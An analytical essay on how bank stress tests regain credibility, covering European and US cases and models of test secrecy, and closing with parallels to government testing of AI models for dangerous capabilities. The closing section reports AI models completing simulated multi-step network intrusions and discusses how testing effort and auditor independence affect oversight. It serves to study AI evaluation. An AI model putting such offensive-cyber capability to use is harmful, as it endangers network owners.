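Suppose an investor is 80% confident that a bank is sound and 90% confident that the regulator is strict. Sound banks always pass. A strict regulator passes one weak bank in ten, and a lax one passes all of them. The investor therefore gives a weak bank a 19% chance of passing (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1). The table shows how the investor's beliefs change as banks that passed turn out to be weak.

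| False passes so far | Belief that the regulator is strict | Confidence in the next bank that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% |
| One | 47% | 87% |
| Two | 8% | 81% |

After two false passes, another pass barely raises the investor's confidence above 80%, even if the regulator was strict all along but unlucky. But a lax regulator in this example never fails a weak bank, so failing one would prove that the regulator was strict. Real regulators can be lax and still fail a few small banks. To regain credibility, a discredited regulator may therefore have to announce a shortfall so large that a lax one would have hidden it.

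### Ireland, March 2011

Both Irish banks in the 2010 European test passed it but then needed more state money. Honohan (2011), the governor of Ireland's central bank, said in *Additional capital requirements for four Irish banks* that the central bank's next test was "designed to respond to market scepticism". It covered four banks with about 80% of the banking system's assets.

The central bank hired BlackRock Solutions, an American firm, to estimate losses from data on individual loans. BlackRock assumed, based on British experience, that leniency towards borrowers in arrears would eventually fail, and that many people who owed more than their homes were worth would default. Honohan (2012) recalled in *Recapitalisation of Failed Banks* that central bank staff sometimes expected more borrowers to recover, but the bank used only BlackRock's loan-loss estimates to set the capital requirements.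 It also hired another consultancy to challenge BlackRock's work.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) shows how the banks' capital shortfall was calculated. The test largely used the EBA's scenario from that year, and it required banks to keep a core Tier 1 ratio of at least 10.5% in the baseline and 6% under stress.

| Four banks, adverse scenario | € billion |
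|---|---|
| Core capital at the end of 2010 | 13.3 |
| Existing reserves against loan losses | +9.9 |
| Operating profit over three years | +3.9 |
| Capital raised since the end of 2010 | +3.5 |
| Loan losses | −27.7 |
| Losses on assets the banks had to sell | −13.2 |
| Capital left | −10.3 |
| Capital needed for a 6% ratio | 8.4 |
| Shortfall | 18.7 |
| Shortfall with an extra buffer of 5.3 | 24.0 |

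Analysts had expected between €18 billion and €23 billion, according to ForexLive's *New Capital Injections To Give State Majority Stake In All Top Banks*. The government could afford the larger figure because the EU and IMF rescue of November 2010 had set aside €35 billion for the banks.

Honohan's account of the previous year supports the theory that regulators can be more candid about banks when public money is available to support them. In March 2010, the central bank considered demanding enough capital to cover almost any eventuality. It decided against this partly because the cost would have forced the state to seek a rescue at once. The explanation is plausible, though Honohan was defending his own institution's decision.

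The early market response was good. Bank of Ireland's shares rose by 45% in three trading days, and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 10.3% to below 10%, according to a speech in Ireland's parliament defending government policy (Oireachtas 2011).

But the recovery did not last. IMF economists Ong and Pazarbasioglu proposed guidelines for tests run in a crisis in *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* (2013). In a later version, they say the Irish test gained credibility only in September 2011, when an IMF review confirmed that the government was carrying out its plans. Irish financial shares had fallen by 67% in the months before the review. They rose by 79% over the next six months, to about 59% of their earlier level. The test was not the only reason for this rise, because euro-area leaders had also agreed in July to cut the interest rate on Ireland's rescue loans.

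### The EBA's capital exercise, late 2011

A few months after the 2011 European test, the EBA tried to restore credibility without forecasting banks' losses in a hypothetical recession. It valued banks' government bonds at September 2011 market prices and told the banks to reach a core Tier 1 ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012. For example, if a bank had capital of 8, risk-weighted assets of 100 and government bonds worth 1 less than its accounts showed, its capital would fall to 7 and it would need 2 more.

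The initial sample had 71 banks, though the EBA treated six Greek ones separately. In December the EBA put the total shortfall at €114.7 billion, up from €2.5 billion in July. The December total included €30 billion for Greek banks, €26.2 billion for Spanish banks and €15.4 billion for Italian banks. The sample had changed, but most of the increase came from the higher hurdle and the new treatment of government bonds.

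The EBA hired no outside reviewers and did not inspect the banks' loans. Governments had agreed to support their own banks, with loans from the euro-area rescue fund as a last resort. Even so, 27 banks strengthened their capital by a combined €116 billion, according to Comsure's *EBA publishes final report on European banks' recapitalisation* (2012).

The cost of insuring European governments' debt stopped rising in December, but the ECB also began offering banks three-year loans that month. Banks eventually borrowed about €1 trillion, which eased the funding problems that had brought down Dexia. The market response is therefore weak evidence of the capital exercise's effect.

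The EBA had corrected the value of government bonds but relied on the banks' own valuations of their loans. Five months later, Bankia needed €19 billion because many of its loans were bad.

### Spain, 2012

By then, investors doubted Spanish supervisors as well as Spanish banks. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* lists ten outside estimates of the banks' capital needs, ranging from €33 billion to €119 billion.

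The government hired two consultancies, Oliver Wyman and Roland Berger, to make separate estimates of the capital shortfall from aggregate data. In June they put it at between €51 billion and €62 billion. Oliver Wyman then ran a more detailed test of 14 banking groups, which held about 90% of the system's assets. Auditors and property appraisers checked the loans and collateral first. Spanish officials, the European Commission, the ECB, the IMF and the EBA oversaw the work. In September, Oliver Wyman reported that seven groups were short a total of €59 billion in capital, before accounting for planned mergers and tax effects.

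The two rounds used the same hurdles, 9% in the baseline and 6% under stress, and reached similar totals. Yet investors were unconvinced in June and calmer after September. In the six months after the detailed results, the cost of insuring Spanish government debt fell by 0.9 percentage points, and bank shares became less volatile but did not rise.

The September results identified which banks were weak, and the loan review gave investors a reason to trust the figures. Public money was also more certain by then. Euro-area governments had signed an agreement in July to lend Spain up to €100 billion for its banks, and Ong and Pazarbasioglu say confidence improved then, before the detailed test was finished. The ECB's president also promised that month to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. The Spanish case suggests that reporting a large shortfall is not enough to reassure investors, but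 the effects of the loan review and the money cannot be separated.

### The ECB's review of 2014

The ECB's own reputation was at stake in 2014 because it was about to start supervising the banks it was testing. Steffen (2014) pointed out in *Robustness, Validity, and Significance of the ECB's Asset Quality Review* that the ECB would have lost credibility if one of those banks had soon failed because of old loans.

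The ECB's comprehensive assessment began with an asset quality review of more than 800 loan and securities portfolios at 130 banks. National supervisors and outside auditors did much of the inspection under common rules. The review cut the recorded value of the banks' assets by €48 billion and classified another €136 billion of loans and similar assets as non-performing. Broadly, this means that borrowers were unlikely to repay in full or were more than 90 days late.

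The banks then ran the stress test starting from these corrected figures, with minimum capital ratios of 8% in the baseline and 5.5% under stress. In October the ECB announced a €25 billion shortfall, of which €9.5 billion remained after counting capital that banks had already raised that year. The share price reactions described earlier suggest that the results helped investors tell banks apart.

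Europe had made several financial commitments before this assessment.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | Euro-area governments agree to create a temporary rescue fund |
| December 2011 | The ECB begins offering banks three-year loans |
| July 2012 | Governments agree to lend Spain up to €100 billion for its banks |
| August 2012 | The ECB announces a programme to buy the bonds of troubled governments that accept conditions |
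| October 2012 | A permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, opens with €500 billion to lend |

These commitments made a government default less likely, but they did not guarantee every bank a rescue. The permanent fund could lend to a government to support its banks, but the government would owe the debt. The fund could not put money directly into banks until December 2014, after the test results came out. Steffen considered the arrangements unclear and suspected that this had led the ECB to soften its scenario.

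### What the four repairs had in common

| | Ireland, 2011 | EBA, 2011 | Spain, September 2012 | ECB, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who estimated losses | BlackRock and the central bank | Nobody; there was no scenario | Oliver Wyman | Banks, checked by supervisors |
| Check on starting data | Individual loans | Market prices for government bonds | Auditors and property appraisers | Asset quality review |
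| Hurdle | 6% under stress | 9% | 6% under stress | 5.5% under stress |
| Results for each bank | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| Total shortfall | €24 billion | €115 billion | €59 billion | €25 billion |
| Public money | €35 billion set aside | Mainly national | Up to €100 billion | National, with loans to governments |

All four efforts to restore credibility changed the figures the test started from, and all four regulators published results for each bank. In Ireland, Spain and the euro-area assessment, reviewers examined the banks' loans directly. Ireland and Spain had money in place before the results were published, as the United States had in 2009.

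The tests that restored credibility did not generally assume a deeper recession than the discredited ones. The European tests of 2010 and 2011 assumed growth 1.3 and 1.5 standard deviations below its expected path, according to *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, while the American test of 2009 and both Spanish tests assumed a shock of only one standard deviation. Ireland used the EBA's scenario but applied harsher loan losses and a higher hurdle.

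Outside reviewers seem to matter most when supervisors have already lost credibility. American regulators ran their own test in 2009, when bank shares traded at about book value. Before Ireland's test, Irish bank shares traded at only 26% of book value. A consultant has a reputation to protect and did not approve the earlier passing results. But the authorities pay the consultant, so its independence also depends on who oversees the work and whether it publishes its method. The Irish central bank published BlackRock's loan loss estimates alongside its own.

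Ong and Pazarbasioglu count a test as effective if bank share prices, their volatility and the cost of insuring government debt stabilise or improve over the following six months. This measures reasonably well whether markets calmed, but not whether the test calmed them, because so much else happens in six months of a crisis. There were also fewer successful tests than design features on their checklist, too few to establish which features were necessary.

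Honohan acknowledged that scepticism forced the banks to hold more capital than they would otherwise have needed. The Irish central bank expected the new capital to raise Allied Irish Banks' capital ratio immediately from 3.7% to 21.9%, before future losses. Taxpayers provided most of the new capital.

### Larger estimates and later failures

Some economists thought the ECB's 2014 stress test still missed most of the capital shortfall at euro-area banks. In January that year, Sascha Steffen and Viral Acharya had estimated that these banks could need more than €700 billion in a severe crisis, nearly 30 times the shortfall the ECB later announced.

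Much of the gap comes from the measure of capital. Suppose a bank has debts of 95, capital of 5 in its accounts and risk-weighted assets of 50. If it loses 2 in the official scenario, it has capital of 3 left, or 6% of risk-weighted assets, and clears a 5.5% hurdle. But suppose its shares are worth only 3 on the stock market and would lose half their value in a crisis. The bank would then have 1.5 of capital at market value which, added to its debts of 95, gives total assets of 96.5. If it needed capital worth 5% of those assets, it would be 3.3 short.

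Market-based estimates like this can reveal losses that do not appear in banks' accounts, and they do not rely on official risk weights, which may be too low. But share prices also fall when investors expect poor profits, and a measure based on total assets gives government bonds the same weight as risky loans. The higher estimates show how much the ECB's result depended on its definition of capital, but they do not show that €700 billion was missing.

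Later bank failures are more direct evidence. Spain's Banco Popular met the capital thresholds in the 2014 test and ended the 2016 scenario with a capital ratio of about 7%. In June 2017 depositors withdrew so much money that the authorities sold the bank to Santander for €1. The EU-wide test still did not cover liquidity, though doubts about Popular's property loans had helped to start the run.

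Two Italian banks, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, filled the shortfalls that the ECB found in 2014. Supervisors later discovered that both had lent customers money to buy the banks' own shares. Capital raised this way gives little protection, because the bank itself supplied the money. Italy wound up both banks in 2017. An asset quality review can therefore miss serious problems, especially when a bank conceals them.

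The European Court of Auditors also found that a few banks turned out to be short of capital soon after the EBA published its results, even though economic conditions were normal. It did not name them, but the German bank NordLB fits the description. After the 2018 test, it needed about €3.5 billion from its public owners and other savings banks. The EBA replied that a test without a pass mark is meant to show which banks are weaker, and that the bank the auditors seemed to mean had one of the largest falls in capital in the test. This is a fair defence of the test's ranking of banks, but not of its baseline projection, which missed a gap that was already emerging.

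### The auditors' case against the 2018 test

More broadly, the auditors criticized the 2018 adverse scenario for often being milder in countries with weaker economies and more vulnerable banks. In that scenario, Sweden's output fell more than twice as far as Italy's, and unemployment fell in Greece, Spain and Cyprus. Poland's output fell by only 0.2%, so its banks' good results were little evidence of how they would cope with a recession.

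As in 2010, part of the problem was that officials measured the shock against the economic forecast. EU output ended the scenario 8.3% below forecast, the largest gap in any EBA test, but only about 2.7% below its starting level. Forecasts improved after officials had almost finished the scenario, so the scenario became milder in absolute terms. The EBA then asked for output to fall in every country. Some national representatives objected, and the compromise required a total fall of just over zero.

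National authorities also helped write the scenario, and some asked for milder shocks to their own economies. The EBA had about seven staff for the whole exercise and left supervisors to check banks' models. It tested no banks from the five countries with the highest shares of bad loans.

Haselmann and Wahrenburg (2018), in *How demanding and consistent is the 2018 stress test design*, offered a less suspicious explanation for the uneven shocks. The scenario's crisis began outside Europe, so it did more damage to countries that traded heavily. German output fell by 3.3%, compared with 0.8% in Spain. But they doubted that this was the most relevant threat to European banks, and expected the test to produce smaller loan losses than the 2016 one even though its scenario departed further from the growth forecast. They also suspected political bargaining over some of the market shocks.

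In its detailed reply, the EBA cited research by Ireland's central bank that attributed the differences between countries to the scenario's story. The EBA said Sweden's severe shock reflected the risks in its housing market. It also noted that the ECB had separately tested most of the banks from the five missing countries, although the ECB published individual results only for the Greek banks. In a public statement, EBA (2019) promised to consider the auditors' recommendations and said it had already proposed publishing more of each bank's capital requirements.

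The EBA's explanation may well account for the pattern without favouritism. But investors in a Greek or Spanish bank needed to know whether it could survive a deep recession at home, and they could not learn that from a scenario about a foreign crisis, however coherent.

The 2025 test assumed a fall in EU output more than twice as large as in the 2018 test, and the EBA now used its own models to project banks' interest income. Banks lost more than in the 2023 test, but their combined capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points instead of 4.6 because higher profits absorbed more of the losses. All of the banks met their core capital requirements. This may be because they were strong, but it gave investors little new evidence that the EBA would expose a weak bank.

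## Whether banks should know the test in advance

A regulator can publish the results of a stress test without publishing the test itself, which consists of the scenario and the models that turn it into losses. Investors see the results after banks have chosen their loans and securities, but banks that see the scenario and models early enough can choose assets with low projected losses.

Investors also need to know how a test works to judge how much to trust a pass. But a regulator can hardly tell investors without telling the banks. For years the Federal Reserve described its models only broadly. In 2019 it began publishing more detail about some equations, along with the models' predictions for hypothetical loan portfolios. In 2025 it proposed publishing the models in full.

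### Gaming a known model

Suppose the Fed's model predicts that banks will lose 2% on one kind of loan in a recession and 5% on another. A bank with better data expects to lose 6% on the first and 4% on the second. If the bank knows the Fed's figures, it can move $50 billion from the second kind of loan to the first. Its projected losses fall by $1.5 billion, while the losses it would really suffer rise by $1 billion.

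Keeping the Fed's model secret makes it harder for banks to game the test, but it may also discourage useful lending, because a bank can't tell which loans will do badly in the model. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) weighs the risk of gaming against the lost lending.

In their working paper, Leitner and Williams (2020) model a bank choosing between a safe asset and a risky one. In their example, the safe asset always pays 1. The risky one pays 2 in normal times and less than 1 in a crisis, when the bank's shortage of cash also harms the rest of the economy. The bank ignores that harm, so it always prefers the risky asset. The risky asset is better for society only if it would keep enough of its value in a crisis. The bank knows how much the asset would be worth then, but the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model.

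A bank with the safe asset always passes. A bank with the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is high enough. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and bears a cost of c, for instance because its share price falls. The bank therefore chooses the risky asset if

q × u ≥ (1 − q) × c,

where q is its chance of passing and u is what it gains from holding the asset. If the regulator reveals its estimate beforehand, q is either 0 or 1, and the bank ignores what it knows about the asset.

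### An easy test that banks can't see

Suppose 100 banks can each buy a risky asset. The asset is sound for 50 of them and poor for the other 50. A bank gains 1 from holding either kind, but society gains 1 from a sound asset and loses 2 from a poor one. The regulator's model gives each asset a score.

| | High score | Medium score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound asset | 50% | 40% | 10% |
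| Poor asset | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A hard test passes only high scores, while an easy one also passes medium scores. If c is 1.5, a bank will risk failing only if its chance of passing is at least 60% (1.5 / 2.5).

| Test | Sound assets held | Poor assets held | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, banks know their scores | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Easy, banks know their scores | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| Hard, scores secret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
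| Easy, scores secret | 45 | 0 | 45 |

In the hard secret test, a bank with a sound asset has only a 50% chance of passing, so every bank avoids the risk. In the easy secret test, a bank with a sound asset has a 90% chance of passing, while a bank with a poor asset has a 40% chance and still avoids the risk. The easy test works well because banks use their own knowledge to screen out the poor assets.

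Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can freely choose the pass mark always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure. If secrecy makes banks too cautious, the regulator can lower the pass mark until they are willing to buy sound assets.

But the regulator must sometimes fail a bank that it has good reason to think is sound. In the easy secret test, only banks with sound assets take the risk, yet the regulator fails the five that get low scores. If it passed them, banks with poor assets would have nothing to fear. In Leitner and Williams's model, secrecy is still better than full disclosure when the regulator cannot commit to such failures, but the regulator then has less influence over what banks buy.

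### When the regulator should reveal something

If a bank loses only 0.6 by failing, it will accept a 37.5% chance of passing. Banks with poor assets then no longer stay away from the easy secret test, and the net gain drops to 5. A hard secret test raises the net gain to 25 but rejects half the sound assets.

The regulator can improve on both by running the easy test and telling each bank only whether its score is high. All the banks with high scores buy, which adds 25 sound assets and five poor ones. For a bank without a high score, the chance that a poor asset passes is 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%, which is too low to be worth the risk. The chance for a sound asset is 80%, so another 20 sound assets pass. The net gain is 45 − 10 = 35.

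This kind of partial disclosure helps most when failing the test does banks little harm or when they are very keen to take risks. Some banks get good news and become reckless, but the others become more careful because they didn't get it. If the law sets the pass mark so high that secrecy makes banks too timid, the regulator should instead reveal some failing scores, which reassures the remaining banks.

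A single cut-off, such as a pass mark of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, is the best rule if each message must cover one unbroken range of scores. Without that restriction, a regulator can sometimes do better by giving very different scores the same message.

| Scores | Message | How cautious it makes banks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 and 85–100 | A | Least |
| 20–35 and 65–85 | B | More |
| 35–65 | C | Most |

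The message makes banks most cautious when the score is around the pass mark, and less cautious as the score moves towards 0 or 100. Leitner and Williams call this single-peaked disclosure. If a bank with a terrible asset receives message A, it will suspect that its score is below 20 and not buy. A bank with a good asset will find such a low score implausible and buy. Under a simple cut-off, the good news would have encouraged both to buy.

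A supervisor would struggle to defend telling a bank that its result was either excellent or dreadful, without saying which. Once it had seen the scores, it would also be tempted to cheat by sending every bank the message that makes banks most cautious.

### Why secrecy may work less well in practice

The case for secrecy is weaker if banks differ and the regulator must set one pass mark for all of them. Suppose half the banks don't mind failing and the other half would do anything to avoid it. In a secret test, the first half buy every risky asset and the second half buy none, whatever the pass mark. A hard secret test produces a gain of 7.5, half the gain from a hard test whose scores banks know in advance. Leitner and Williams prove that full disclosure can be better than secrecy when banks differ enough. The Fed's 4.5% minimum is the same for every large bank, although the Fed can also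 make the test harder or easier in other ways.

In one numerical example with a fixed pass mark, keeping the test secret is better only when the regulator's model is moderately accurate. This is probably because banks can gain little by gaming a nearly perfect model, while a nearly useless one fails banks almost at random, which discourages good lending as well as bad.

Uncertainty about rules may discourage lending. Leitner and Williams cite research by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggesting that American banks made fewer mortgage loans when they were unsure how new mortgage rules would work. But a bank facing a stress test today has less to fear than one in Leitner and Williams's model, because a bad result usually means a larger stress capital buffer rather than a public failure. The buffer also gives banks that would pass anyway a reason to game the test.

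### The lawsuit and the Fed's proposals

The buffer is a binding requirement, and American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before they impose one. The Fed had not done this for its yearly scenarios or the details of its models. In December 2024 it announced it would change the test, partly because of recent changes in administrative law. Banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the Fed had to take public comments on the scenarios, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*.

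On 24 October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios for the 2026 test. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said the Fed had promised more transparency "in an effort to avoid litigation". She also defended it on principle, saying that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". The package also added guides for more of the scenario's variables, according to a staff memo, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025). The Fed estimated that the changes to models and scenarios would not materially alter total capital requirements.

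Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor and still a Fed governor, disagreed. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, calculated that the new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. Under one of the changes, operational losses, such as those from fraud, would no longer vary with the state of the economy.

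The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new model relied partly on estimates from the banking industry, which would have a reason to make them more optimistic. He also objected that the Fed was publishing its models before finding out whether the public thought it should, since it could not "un-disclose" them if the comments showed that disclosure was a mistake.

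### The 2026 test

On 4 February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios very similar to those it had proposed in October. It also kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in response to comments. Barr voted against both decisions. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) said the freeze left buffers at outdated levels and showed that the comment process was already making the test stagnate. Another governor, Lisa Cook, called the freeze necessary to preserve the test's credibility, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

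Cook's position makes sense because of the timing. The proposed scenarios had been public since October, and the test used banks' balance sheets from the end of 2025, so banks had about two months to prepare for a particular recession. But with the buffers frozen, they had little to gain from doing so.

In the June results, the 32 banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, less than the 2.8-point fall in 2024, which was the largest of the past seven years according to S&P Global (2026). The Federal Reserve Board called the scenario similar in severity to the previous one, but some parts were milder and others harsher.

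| Change in the scenario | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | −3.3 points | −1.8 points |

Projected loan losses rose, partly because banks had lent about 10% more during 2025. But the Federal Reserve found that higher interest income more than offset the increase. Banks had been earning more, and interest rates fell less in the new scenario. The good result was therefore partly due to the scenario.

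Many banks lost out from the freeze on capital requirements. Risk Quantum's analysis in *DFAST 2026* found that 23 of the 30 banks with comparable earlier results lost less capital than in their previous test. Without the freeze, 16 banks might have had their buffers cut, though First Citizens' buffer would have risen.

### The final rules

The Fed made its reforms final on 30 September 2026, almost unchanged from the proposals. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, describes the main provisions. The yearly comments will cover the scenarios and any major changes to the models, and the two-year averaging of results will start in 2028. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes larger losses will count. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements.

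In early December the banking groups decided to drop their lawsuit, according to 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), another Chinese news report. They said the Fed now disclosed its models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test, which let banks plan their capital better.

The 2026 results can't show whether publishing the models leads banks to game the test, because the Fed mostly used its old models and the results had no effect on capital buffers. The 2027 test should provide the first real evidence.

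### Is publishing the test worth the risk?

The banks' legal argument is strong, because a costly requirement is hard to contest when nobody outside the Fed can see the models it is based on.

Their complaint about volatility is a better argument for averaging results than for publishing the models, since the Fed could have averaged results while keeping its models secret. But averaging makes a bank's buffer slower to reflect a new risk.

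Publication should also help outsiders find mistakes, as SunTrust did in 2009. But banks have little reason to report mistakes that favour them, so Barr warned that their comments would only push requirements down. Suppose a model contains ten errors that each raise a bank's requirement by 0.1 percentage points and ten that each lower it by the same amount, so that they cancel out. If the bank points out only the first ten and the Fed corrects them, the requirement will be one percentage point too low.

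The first round of comments slightly supports this worry. The Fed's revisions to the 2026 market shock included smaller shocks for some mortgage securities and commodities, according to FindKnowDo. But the changes were minor, and the Fed said they made the shocks more consistent and plausible. Publishing the models also lets academics and campaign groups look for errors that favour banks, if they have the time and the data.

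Gaming is probably more dangerous when many banks do it at once. If 30 banks all buy an asset whose risk the Fed's model underestimates, that one error weakens the whole banking system, and the banks may all try to sell at once in a crisis. Leitner and Williams suggest that even the Fed's older practice of showing results for hypothetical portfolios could have encouraged banks to copy those portfolios. The second market shock should make gaming somewhat harder, because a hedge against one shock may not work against the other, though banks that see both shocks early enough can hedge against both.

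Barr also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk models and manage their business to suit the Fed's. Secrecy may not prevent this. Leitner and Williams point out that banks facing a secret test might put their effort into predicting the regulator's model instead of measuring their risks.

The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is the most worrying precedent for a slow response to new risks. Their regulator published its model in full, then left it largely unchanged while the mortgage market became much riskier. The Fed's rules require it to seek comments every year, which gives it regular occasions to update its models, but they also make each major change slower and easier for banks to oppose.

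Some critics would rather stop using the test to set capital. Barr proposed separating the two in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to use stress tests as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Separating the two would weaken the legal case for publishing the models and let the Fed change its scenarios without warning. But the Fed would still need another way to set each bank's capital. A flat requirement would ignore differences in risk that the stress test picks up, and relying on supervisors' judgement could leave banks with even less to examine than they had before the lawsuit.

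## What carries over to government tests of AI capabilities

Governments have begun testing AI models to find out whether people could use them to break into computer networks or make weapons. Like bank supervisors, the testers must decide how hard to make a test, which result should cause alarm, how much to publish and what to do next. But a bank that passes a stress test is supposed to be safe, whereas a model that completes a hacking task has a dangerous ability.

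### Who tests AI models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads similar work. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give it early versions of their models to evaluate, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

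A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of up to a month before a model's release, Newsday reported. The White House finished its framework for these reviews by August and would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from policy advocates, asked President Trump in September to publish the framework.

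On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duties.

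The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work, which is a narrower job than stress testing and closer to the Federal Reserve's old reviews of banks' risk management. The auditor could find that every control works and still miss a danger that none of them covers, much as the European tests missed sovereign default.

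The companies also choose their own auditors. In Ireland and Spain, the authorities hired the outside reviewers who helped restore confidence in bank tests. Before 2008, by contrast, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the ratings proved far too high. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments and might gain from stricter rules.

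The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, proposes that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on what they find. An outside auditor who fails these conditions adds little credibility. According to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. Such a body could stop each company from picking its own tester, but the industry might still influence it.

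### Matching the design choices

Kathryn Judge, the law professor who argued that crisis tests need a backstop, also wrote about bank stress tests for Microsoft, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. She says the 2009 American test was rigorous because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) matches six mechanisms from Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, with counterparts for AI. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, which can be dangerous before any release. Mehta argues that AI governance has the same two gaps as banking regulation before 2008. Finding a risk doesn't mean anyone will act on it, and reviewing one model at a time can miss a risk building up across the industry.

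*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies stress tests, including reverse stress tests, to AI agents in finance. A government could run a reverse stress test on AI by starting from an outcome, such as a hospital network going down, and asking which abilities a model would need to cause it.

The table matches the main choices in a bank test with those in a test of an AI model.

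| Choice | Bank stress test | AI capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Depth and type of recession | Difficulty of the task, and the time, tools and attempts the model gets |
| Hurdle | Minimum capital ratio | Level of ability that calls for extra precautions |
| Disclosure | Verdicts, ratios, loan losses | Success rates, methods, full or redacted findings |
| Backstop | Public money for weak banks | Delayed release, restricted access or safeguards, ready before the result |

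Testing effort matters as much as the task. Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 5% of attempts. If testers try ten times, all ten attempts will fail 60% of the time, and the testers may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in. Testing a model on a hard task with few attempts is like testing a bank against a severe recession with lenient loss estimates. A model's failure is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would.

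Hurdles are harder to define for AI than for banks. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. "Many" and "hardened" leave more room for judgement than a capital ratio of 4.5%. OpenAI also wrote the threshold itself, whereas regulators set the hurdles for banks.

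When early tests could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level, OpenAI stepped up testing of its safeguards and security without waiting for proof. This approach errs on the side of caution, like a stress test that fails some sound banks. It makes sense if missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

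AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months on it, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. They followed good security practice and did not plant a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" than it did.

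| OpenAI model | Zero Energy results |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 runs |

If all three models had failed, the results could not have ranked them. An observer who had thought the range impossible for any model would have learned nothing, just as investors learn nothing from a bank test that every bank is certain to fail. Because the Astra models succeeded, Sol's failure also shows that it fell short of a level other models can reach.

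But Zero Energy may soon stop being informative again. With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a success rate of at least 78%, and 11 in 11 suggest at least 76%, so these results can't show which Astra model is the better hacker. If the next model also succeeds every time, its success rate won't show whether it is slightly or vastly more capable.

More detailed measures help, for the same reason that a capital ratio is more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps, so AISI could measure its progress even in failed attempts. On Zero Energy, time and cost can still distinguish between models that always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

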